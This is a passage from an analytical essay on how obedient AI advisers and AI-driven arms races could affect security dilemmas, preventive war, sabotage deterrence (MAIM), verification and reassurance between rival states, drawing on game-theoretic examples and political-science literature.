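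AI should also speed up the checking, since a machine may be able to read the second sensor immediately. A government that can retaliate after absorbing an attack can wait for that sensor, or for the first explosion, rather than act on a 9 per cent chance. So the loss of warning time is most dangerous when a state already fears for its hidden weapons, and measures that protect those weapons also give the president more time. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike therefore weaken both worries.

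Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident, which offers some further reassurance. But that evidence comes from wars that people chose to begin, so it is less informative about a crisis in which both sides have delegated the first response to machines.

### Weapons that look like ordinary software

In the safer worlds Jervis describes, states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. AI makes this harder. Suppose Orland promises that its drones will only defend the river. Vesk can count the drones, but software that recognises a tank crossing the river can also recognise a tank parked in Vesk, and a software update can change the targets overnight.

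Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian versions look alike, and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. To check a state's compliance, inspectors would need its algorithms, its training data and details of how it used them, which would expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Nuclear inspectors did not face this problem, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make older weapons harder to tell apart from civilian technology too. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and concealed missiles could pass for an ordinary one.

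Vaynman and Volpe do not think military AI will inevitably be hard to tell apart from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while civilian rockets stood in the open, so observers could easily tell them apart. Planners had wanted missiles that would survive an attack and rockets that could lift heavy loads, not to help inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could now deliberately make military AI distinguishable by running it on separate hardware or giving it technical marks that civilian AI lacks.

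This would help distinguish military systems from civilian ones, but Jervis asked whether a military system is for attack or defence. An inspector who knew that a data centre belonged to Orland's army would still not know whether its AI was planning to defend the river or attack across it.

Computer chips are easier to count than software. Miles Brundage, another contributor, points out that a few firms make most advanced chips, and that a chip can do only so many calculations a second. Governments might therefore account for most of a rival's computing power and shrink the unexplained remainder. He admits that knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Still, a limit on total computing power could reassure a rival in a way that a promise about software could not.

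### When the rival will be stronger later

Fast progress in AI could also create the commitment problem that leads to preventive war. In Fearon's example of the disputed territory, the rising state could at least hand over a year's income from the land. The leading state in an AI race may have no gains to share until the race is over.

Suppose states A and B are competing over a prize worth 100 that neither can collect until later, and war would reduce each one's payoff by 10. If they fought today, A would win 60 per cent of the time. A could therefore expect 50 from war and B could expect 30, so both would prefer any lasting deal that gave A between 50 and 70. But B's AI programme is improving, and by the time the prize can be collected, A's chance of winning a war will have fallen to 30 per cent. B could then expect 60 from fighting, so it will not let A have more than 40. A expects this,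 so it fights now for 50 rather than wait for at most 40.

As with Orland and Vesk, no promise from the rising state would hold. Better forecasting does not help, because if A's obedient AI correctly predicts B's gains, A only becomes surer that it should attack.

The cost of war limits the danger in this example, because A attacks only if its chance of winning will fall by more percentage points than the two sides' costs added together, which here is 20 points. If war cost each side 40, the chance would have to fall by more than 80 points, so nuclear powers would have a reason to fight only if they expected an enormous shift. B could also prevent the war by paying A in advance with something other than the prize. A payment of between 10 and 30, depending on the later deal A expected, would be enough, and B would still be better off than if it had fought. Giving A access to the technology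 itself might do more, because it would also reduce the shift in power that A feared, but it would leave A better armed, which B might not accept.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that such a war is improbable in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The example suggests one reason. A state with a monopoly would have a large advantage to protect and might expect to win with few losses, whereas a state falling behind would have to attack a strong rival on the basis of a forecast.

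Because A bases its decision on what it expects to happen, Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. The newsletter Import AI describes the trap this creates for people who work on AI policy. They can teach leaders how much AI might change the world, which could frighten them into attacking, or say little and hope for the best. An obedient AI has less choice, because it has to give its honest estimate if its president asks how far behind the country will be in five years.

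Experts also disagree about whether slower progress would help. Sarah Kreps, the lead contributor to the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A government could accept both arguments and seek more transparency without more speed.

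### A race run in self-defence

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Americans who advocate racing to build it usually say that the United States must have it first because the country could not live safely under a rival that did. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in AI.

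Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the advocates' premises that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states understand this and care mainly about survival. If so, a rival that saw an American project nearing success would face a threat to its existence. It might well choose a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, despite the risk of escalation.

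Katzke and Futerman object to each of three ways the United States could avoid this danger. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to beat them. It might keep the project secret, but that would be hard given the electricity, chips and researchers involved. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Good security against spies would not solve the problem either, because rivals who could no longer keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

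Katzke and Futerman also quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They contrast this with Chinese strategists' idea of strategic stability, which depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. Even if the superiority were meant only to protect democracies, it would remove the mutual vulnerability that makes China feel safe.

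They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will too. This low threshold depends on the payoff of 10, which reflects their view that racing is extremely dangerous. In a less hopeful example elsewhere, a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government does not, would still go ahead.

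Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, let the payoffs vary. Each of two countries chooses a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c* from catastrophic risks such as losing control of the AI. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has only a chance *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival is then worthwhile when

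(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16. When the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by 10, each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would have had if both had been careful. When the risk lowers payoffs by 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too. But racing is still an equilibrium, however large *c* is, because once a rival has accelerated, the country bears the risk anyway and may as well improve its chance of coming first.

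Repeating the choice over several years can help, because each country can punish the other for speeding up. Abraham and colleagues find that this works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year, since the game ends when AGI arrives. Their model keeps that likelihood constant. If it rises as the technology improves, the threat of later punishment will weaken just when restraint matters most. Both countries in the model also have the same information and the same view of the risks, and neither can attack. The model therefore leaves out the uncertainty about motives that drives the security dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) develops further models of the race, in which shared risks that build up over time could make the countries willing to cooperate.

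Fearon's argument implies that the gap between *A* and *B* is smaller than most advocates of racing believe, at least for countries with nuclear weapons. If the loser of the race could still destroy the winner's cities, the winner could not conquer it, so both countries would have less reason to race or to attack a rival that was ahead. Leaders who believed the gap was large would still be dangerous, though for now they may not believe it very strongly. Mazarr says in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

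### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using states' fear of falling behind to keep relations between them stable. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They think that sabotage is relatively easy and that the great powers already deter one another in this way.

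Mazarr, who had criticised the idea earlier with two RAND colleagues, does not find the threat credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first, so each would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

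Covert sabotage partly avoids Mueller's first objection, because spoiling one training run does not require hitting hundreds of targets. But he points out that attacks small enough to hide are also likely to have limited effects, and a state that expects to go undetected is hard to deter from trying. States relying on MAIM must therefore choose between sabotage that is easy to carry out but may not stop a project, and attacks that might stop it but could start a war. MAIM also makes the spiral worse in one respect, because Orland would have to prepare to attack Vesk's data centres even if it wanted only to be safe, and Vesk could not tell those preparations from the opening moves of a war.

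Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, stay roughly level in AI, watch each other closely, and protect themselves against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Resilience suits a security dilemma because dispersing data centres and improving computer security does little to threaten other states.

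That is true as long as the data centres are not producing a decisive weapon. If they are, protecting them protects the weapon, and a rival might feel it had to attack before the protection was finished. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no such moment will come. He concedes that a single clear threshold could change how both governments see the race. His strategy therefore suits gradual progress, while MAIM suits progress with a clear threshold, and neither government can yet be sure which to expect.

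Brundage suggests making threats less alarming by tying them to safety and security standards that states have agreed on beforehand. Orland could then threaten action against Vesk for breaking a particular rule, and Vesk would know how to avoid the action. Under MAIM as Mazarr describes it, Vesk would have to guess how much progress Orland would tolerate.

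## The view that capable, loyal advisers would calm spirals

Neither president in the strike game wants a war, so an adviser that serves either of them well should look for ways to avoid one. An obedient AI can do this without caring about peace or the people across the river, as long as it recognises that its own government would regard an unwanted war as a disaster. Optimists can accept that on the worst day of a crisis an honest adviser may have nothing better to suggest than a strike. They would say that a good adviser could have spent the previous ten years making such a day less likely.

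The advice could help even if only one side had it. If Vesk knows that Orland's AI will argue against needless attacks, and that Orland's president listens, Vesk has less reason to strike first. Orland then has less to fear, so the same reasoning that increases suspicion in the strike game can also reduce it.

### How a state's own moves look to its rival

According to *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008), a government has to judge whether a rival's military preparations are defensive or aggressive, and then choose whether to respond with deterrence or reassurance. Booth and Wheeler call the skill that helps with both decisions "security dilemma sensibility". A leader who has it can see that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that the leader's own actions may have caused that fear. Their example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who began to understand after 1985 how threatening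 Soviet forces looked to the West, and offered to eliminate the most threatening parts of them.

The Bush administration presented American missile defence as protection against a limited attack from a country such as Iran or North Korea. Critics in the countries it might be used against pointed out that a shield could also support a disarming strike by American missiles.

An AI could raise this kind of objection before a government spent the money. When Orland's generals asked for long-range missiles, it could list the Vesk airfields within range, predict how Vesk's planners would interpret the purchase, and estimate their likely response. It could then look for alternatives that would hold the river equally well but could not reach those airfields, such as mines, short-range anti-tank weapons and better-protected depots. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence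 think tank RUSI, Leo Keay imagines specialised models dividing up such work. One might model how an adversary sees events, another how a war could escalate, and another how to end it. Keay thinks they would be useful for showing leaders many paths a crisis could take, though he does not expect them to predict which one it will follow.

Butterfield doubted that rivals could understand each other this well. Herz disagreed. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place*, he believed that two adversaries could come to see each other's hostility as a defensive response to their own actions. Gorbachev's case supports Herz's view, but Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and could act on his own understanding, whereas an adviser would have to persuade someone else.

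Better estimates of the chance of attack might also help. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". In the strike game, a government loses 20 if it launches a successful surprise attack, 100 if it is surprised and 80 if both sides strike. A government that always assumed the worst would strike in every crisis, because losing 80 is better than losing 100. If its AI correctly put the chance of attack at 10 per cent, its expected loss would be 10 if it waited and 26 if it struck.

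It is hard to know whether the 10 per cent estimate is right. An adviser is well calibrated if events it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about a tenth of the time. A government can check this for elections or harvests, but surprise attacks by great powers are too rare for such a check. Booth and Wheeler also argue that no government can be completely certain about another's motives, so even a very good adviser will usually have to report some risk that the rival is greedy.

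### How a gesture lowers suspicion

A state can lower its rival's estimate of that risk by doing something a greedy state would be less willing to do. Suppose Vesk puts the chance that Orland is greedy at 40 per cent. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a greedy Orland would certainly attack in the next crisis and a security-seeking Orland would certainly wait. If Vesk's strike threshold is 20 per cent, it should strike first.

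Orland's AI now suggests moving the long-range missiles to a distant depot, where officers from Vesk can count them. Perhaps 90 per cent of security seekers would do this, and 30 per cent of greedy states would do it to lull their rivals. Of every 100 states that look like Orland, 60 are security seekers, of which 54 move their missiles, and 40 are greedy, of which 12 do. So 12 of the 66 states that move their missiles are greedy, or about 18 per cent. Vesk's suspicion has fallen below its threshold, so Vesk should wait.

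Vesk's suspicion has not fallen far below that level. A second gesture of the same kind would cut it to 7 per cent, as long as a greedy state that had faked one gesture was no more likely than other greedy states to fake the next. Of the 34 states that keep their missiles where they are, 28 are greedy, so a refusal to move them would have raised Vesk's suspicion to 82 per cent. An adviser therefore has to notice which gestures the rival expects, as well as which ones would be safe to make.

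Vesk has to make a gesture too. If Orland remains frightened, it may attack without being greedy, so the chance of an attack is higher than Vesk's estimate of the chance that Orland is greedy.

Andrew Kydd explains why such gestures can work in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A security seeker and a greedy state both suffer if they hold back and their rival takes advantage. But a greedy state that holds back also gives up its own chance to take advantage, so it has less reason to run the risk. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

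His model has two rounds with different stakes. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a version in which a security seeker gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if its rival exploits it. A greedy state's payoffs differ only in that it gets 2 from exploiting and 1 from mutual cooperation. With only one round, a security seeker would cooperate only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to be another security seeker.

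An earlier round with different stakes can do better. Call the probability that the rival is a security seeker *t*, and suppose it is below one half. With these payoffs, the first round separates the two kinds of state if its stakes, as a multiple of the second round's, lie between

2*t* and 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If the stakes of the first round are too low, a greedy state will cooperate in order to cheat later, and if they are too high, security seekers will be too frightened to cooperate. When *t* is one third, the first round can be worth anything from two thirds of the second to twice as much. When *t* is one tenth, it has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second. The range never disappears, so Kydd concludes that security seekers can always reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first. But it becomes very narrow, and an AI might be much better than a foreign ministry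 at finding a first round of the right size.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The payoffs secretly made each player benign or hostile, and players were told the chance that their partner was benign. As Kydd predicted, benign pairs cooperated most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Riskier cooperation was also a more reliable sign that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

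When players started with a one in three chance of a benign partner, benign pairs still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. An optimist can say that a capable adviser would close this gap between theory and behaviour. That may be true, but the players already knew the exact odds and payoffs, which real governments never do, so better estimates would not have been enough to help them. They would have needed an adviser to work out what followed from the odds and payoffs, and they would have had to believe the adviser.

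### Sharing secrets without giving them away

Fearon's private information problem is harder to solve with gestures, because a state may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. Suppose that in the $100 game there is one chance in four that Vesk has found a weak point in Orland's defences. Vesk would win a war 80 per cent of the time if it has, and 40 per cent if it hasn't. After the $20 cost of fighting, war is worth $60 to Vesk in the first case and $20 in the second. Orland does better on average by offering $20 and risking a war than by offering $60 to be safe, so it offers $20 and they fight one time in four. Vesk could prevent the war by showing Orland the weak point, but Orland would then repair it and still offer only $20.

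DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study players that act through computer programs able to inspect each other. A program can be written to reveal a secret only if the other program is already committed to a suitable response. For example, Vesk's program would show the weak point only to a program that was bound to offer at least $60 after seeing it. They prove that under certain conditions such players can reach outcomes that waste nothing, without a mediator. They also describe cases where this works but simply publishing the secret would not. In the later *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, they point out that earlier research on such programs neglected private information.

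This would be hard to put into practice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Vesk would also need to know that Orland was actually running the program Vesk had inspected. And if Orland's AI is obedient, its president can ask what it learned and tell it to ignore the deal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that, in general, people cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it, and argues that the problem is especially acute among AI agents that can process and exploit information at scale.

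States can share proposed settlements more easily than secrets. Vesk has no reason to trust a treaty drafted by Orland's AI, but it can have its own AI check the text for traps. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggests that AI could help rivals find agreements too complex for negotiators to work out unaided. He adds that the systems need not be impartial, because systems with different biases can check one another.

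AI might also reduce honest disagreement about who would win a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would misjudge each other's strength because they analyse information differently, and he recommends designing AI to analyse it more as people do. If the same reasoning applies between states, two governments with similar AI advisers should disagree less than two governments relying on their own generals. But Goldstein also stresses that AI capabilities are hard to measure, and in a war fought with AI, each adviser would have to measure the other's capabilities.

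### Promises a state can be held to

Conditional promises could also ease Fearon's commitment problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a promise to cooperate only if the other player does the same can solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. An unconditional promise does not, because the other player still does best by cheating.

An agreement not to attack still needs enforcement. In the version of the $100 game where a surprise attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $60 to each side, so no division of the money would deter both. If each side instead deposited $15 with a neutral bank and lost it by attacking, an attack would be worth only $45, and an even split would hold. AI could make such arrangements more practical by watching both sides continuously and quickly establishing who attacked. But a deposit would do little to restrain a government that expected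 its victory to be final.

Arms limits are a more familiar kind of bargain, and they depend on verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the forces concerned. AI could help with such inspections by comparing satellite images with declared numbers or by identifying the few sites inspectors should visit.

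Checking a rival's AI is harder than using AI to check its missiles. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no measurement of an AI system yet gives warning of harmful behaviour the way a neutron count identifies a warhead. Tools for looking inside a neural network are not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

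Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They accept that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. This works only if governments use the access they have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but that nobody had ever conducted one.

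If verification worked, it would help most against preventive war, because inspectors who could confirm that a rival was keeping to a limit would give a state less reason to fear the rival's growth.

### Drexler's argument for defensive stability

Drexler expects AI to change which bargains are possible. He argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can be confident of winning such a race, because nobody knows what the next systems will be able to do, what a rival has secretly learned, or how untested AI weapons would perform against each other. He thinks this uncertainty will last and should push governments towards cooperation. He also thinks it would be dangerous for a state to become confident of winning, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack.

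He is more confident about the long run. He expects advanced AI to make it possible to design, build and deploy complicated systems very quickly and in enormous numbers. Great powers could then surround themselves with defensive systems and use AI-assisted verification to show each other that the systems were defensive.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) called it an open question whether AI would prove more useful for attack or for defence. Drexler replies in effect that the answer depends on how many offensive and defensive weapons states build. Suppose each interceptor has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping a missile, independently of the others. If states agreed to build 100 interceptors for every missile, fewer than one missile in a hundred would get through. Defence would win even if attack had the advantage weapon for weapon. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* describes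 this as a move from the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds to the safest.

He thinks the main obstacles are political. Governments may not realise that mutual defence is feasible, military institutions are organised around winning, and each side fears that the other will exploit any restraint. A government that knew mutual defence was feasible could therefore press its rival to cooperate, mainly by warning it how dangerous the race was for both. The offer would also test the rival, which would look more like a greedy state if it knew mutual security was possible and still refused.

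Drexler's illustrative payoffs raise a problem for this view. Each side gets 95 if both cooperate, while a state that dominates a cooperative rival gets 100 and the rival gets −100. If both pursue domination, either could win or lose. Drexler says that informed and rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. But with these payoffs, a state that was sure its rival would cooperate would gain 5 by cheating, and if the rival did not cooperate, competing would be better than certain defeat. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so understanding the situation would not be enough to make states cooperate. They would also need verification that could catch a cheat before it won, or they would have to be security seekers who value domination at less than 95.

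Timing is another difficulty. Drexler expects the mass deployment of defences to come last, after secure software, verification and a huge expansion of manufacturing. A factory that could produce millions of interceptors could probably produce millions of attack drones, and could do so before the defences were ready. Defences that only one side has also frighten its rival, as American missile defence did. Drexler's plan therefore requires rivals to deploy defences in step, and he recommends that governments prepare such plans now, while they still compete.

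### When the rival has a clever adviser too

A greedy Orland would also have a loyal and capable AI, and could ask it which gestures Vesk would find most convincing. If this raised the share of greedy states willing to move their missiles from 30 to 70 per cent, the gesture would reduce Vesk's suspicion only from 40 to 34 per cent, and Vesk should strike. Vesk would be just as suspicious of a security-seeking Orland that made the same gesture sincerely.

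Kydd's theory holds up better against this than the simple example does, since it already assumes that greedy states act as cleverly as they can. The sacrifice has to be real, but if Vesk can see that the missiles have gone, it doesn't matter who suggested moving them. AI does more damage to reassurance that a rival can't check, which might rest on forged records, dummy missiles or an eloquent account of Orland's peaceful intentions.

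Even truthful evidence can mislead. Suppose Orland shows Vesk a war game in which Orland's forces fail to cross the river. If a force capable of crossing would fail one simulation in ten by bad luck, a failure is some evidence that Orland can't cross, provided it ran only one simulation. But an AI can quickly run 20, and there is an 88 per cent chance that a capable force will fail at least one of them. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse someone who publishes the result of one test but can privately run more and reveal only the helpful ones. They show that when the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests there could be, and the sender would gain from being selective, the sender is less persuasive than if it could not run extra tests. Vesk would be right to discount the war game, and Orland might do better to let Vesk's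 officers choose the simulations.

An adviser can also manipulate a rival without lying about its government's plans. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) models a player who chooses which of its future moves to announce, and when, and announces them truthfully. Each announcement rules out some possibilities and so changes what the opponent considers sensible. A few announcements can steer even a very complicated game.

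Disclosure can also hurt the state that an adviser is trying to protect. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker does not know which, so it chooses a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2. The defender then acquires an AI that shares its goals, knows whether it is strong, and can prove its strength publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. When the defender is weak, the attacker infers this from the AI's silence and launches a major attack, and the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI made no mistakes and stayed loyal.

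The defender would be better off if it could commit its AI to permanent silence, but it can't do so credibly, because a defender that turned out to be strong would want its AI to speak. Mattsson and colleagues prove only that such cases exist. In the $100 game, by contrast, a Vesk with no secret advantage loses nothing when a stronger Vesk can prove its strength, because Orland would offer it $20 anyway. Whether openness calms a rival depends partly on what the rival would do if it learned that a state was weak, and a competent adviser should work this out before recommending inspections.

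### A new government

These methods provide evidence only about the present. Vesk can learn from the missile move about the government that ordered it, but Orland may hold an election next spring that replaces it. Booth and Wheeler describe the same worry in Beijing, where leaders might accept that one American administration had no aggressive plans for its missile defences but have no guarantee about the next. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a greedy government will replace a security-seeking one, Vesk's suspicion will rise from 18 per cent to 22 per cent in a year, back above its threshold. Orland would have to keep making gestures to stop that suspicion from rising.

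Obedient AI does not help here and may make things worse. Officials and generals who had spent years building trust with Vesk might resist a new president who wanted to exploit that trust, or at least resign and complain to the newspapers. An AI that serves whoever holds office would give the new president everything it had learned about what Vesk believes and why. An AI bound by treaty to several states might behave differently, but it would not be obedient to Orland alone.

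An obedient adviser's best option is probably to favor gestures that are slow to reverse. A new president of Orland could bring missiles back from a depot in a week. If Orland had scrapped them, rebuilding would take years, and Vesk could see it happening and respond. But Orland would also be without the missiles for those years if Vesk elected a greedy government instead.

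## The view that most wars do not come from mutual fear

In all the views so far, frightened states do much of the damage. Even when the strike game included greedy governments, most of the danger at low shares came from security seekers who preferred peace. Some political scientists and historians doubt that wars usually start this way. One group thinks that a war needs an aggressor. Another thinks that states are right to fear each other, so no adviser could talk them out of it. If either group is right, an AI that is good at calming spirals is much less useful.

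### A world without aggressors

Randall Schweller, an American political scientist, made the first objection in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). He asked why any state would feel threatened if every state wanted only to survive. In his view, anarchy alone does not produce war, because some state must also want what belongs to another, or at least be suspected of wanting it. He also argued that a greedy state does not create a security dilemma, because the threat is real and its neighbours are right to arm. In an earlier article he had complained that theorists neglected states that go to war for profit. For example, fear does not explain very well why Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had almost defeated the French.

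Charles Glaser replied to Schweller in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, arguing that uncertainty about motives, combined with a security dilemma, is enough to make security seekers compete even if no predator exists. The strike game supports him, since in one version any suspicion made war certain between governments that all preferred peace. But suspicion needs an initial cause, and Schweller can answer that real aggressors sustain it.

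Glaser also argues that a state can be both greedy and afraid. Suppose Vesk wants Orland's river port and also fears an attack from Orland. If Orland chooses not to buy missiles, the port becomes easier to take, but Vesk loses one of its two reasons for fighting. Either effect could be larger, so restraint may still be the right policy. Glaser thinks one-sided concessions are always a mistake against a greedy rival that already feels safe, but not always against other rivals.

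Shiping Tang, a Chinese scholar of international relations, defended the theory by narrowing it. In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), he reserved the term for cases in which neither side has malign intentions. Hitler's wars are therefore not evidence against the theory, because this definition excludes them. Herz and Jervis had also not claimed that the security dilemma caused every war. The narrower definition is sensible, but it leaves open how many wars fit it.

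### Intentions that nobody can verify

John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states need not be greedy to seek dominance. Great powers want above all to survive, but each has some ability to attack the others, none can be certain what the others intend, and nobody will rescue a state that guesses wrong. He concludes that the safest position is to be the strongest power in the region, and that a state risks its survival if it passes up a chance of superiority. On this account, two states that arm against each other have understood their situation correctly, so an AI would have no misunderstanding to clear up.

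Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends the premise about uncertainty, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, he accepts that great powers set off dangerous spirals when they arm against one another, but he doesn't think they can avoid it. His later book examines supposed cases of mutual trust, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He concludes that these states still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage.

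This argument is most persuasive about the distant future. An adviser planning Orland's navy has to allow for Vesk's future governments, however well it understands the current one.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disputed Rosato's article in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*. Glaser had already explained in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* why uncertainty does not justify assuming the worst. A state that has learned nothing new about its rival should keep its existing estimate of the rival's intentions, and a worst-case policy can be needlessly provocative. Mearsheimer would say that survival is too important to stake on an estimate, but a state that arms against a small risk to its survival may create a larger one.

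Andrew Kydd thinks that states can often learn more about each other's motives. He argues that public debate in a mature democracy is hard to stage merely to deceive foreigners, so they can learn something about the country's motives from it. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), he concluded that security seekers can usually recognise one another, and that when war does come, at least one state is probably a real aggressor. Kydd therefore rejects Rosato's pessimism but agrees with much of what Schweller said about war. His argument also suggests that if ministers settle policy in private conversations with an AI instead of arguing in parliament, rivals lose some of the evidence that might have reassured them.

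Evan Braden Montgomery takes a position between these in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006). He points out that a military gesture large enough to reveal a state's motives will often leave that state open to attack. Safer gestures reveal little, because a greedy state could make them too. Kydd's model has a version of this problem, since very few sizes of gesture work when suspicion is high.

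### Counting preemptive wars

If mutual fear were a common cause of war, one would expect many wars to have begun with a preemptive strike. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter (1995) examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began this way: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 as American-led forces advanced towards its border, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967.

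RAND's *Striking First* (2006) also finds it "extremely rare" for a state to face both a nearly certain attack and a large advantage from striking first. Israel's choice in 1967 was relatively easy because both conditions seemed to hold. When the threat is uncertain and the advantage small, leaders usually prefer deterrence.

Leaders also weigh consequences that a military planner might leave out. On 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She decided against a preemptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American support. In the strike game, she faced a high *a*, the loss from striking a rival that waits. If *a* is 60 instead of 20, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a review of past cases, a moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States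 did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. An obedient AI would take such an aversion into account only if it understood that its government had one.

Lindley's wider count in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) gives a larger figure. He studied the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how he classified cases. The states that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which suggests they acted out of desperation, since aggressors in general usually had at least twice the power of their victims.

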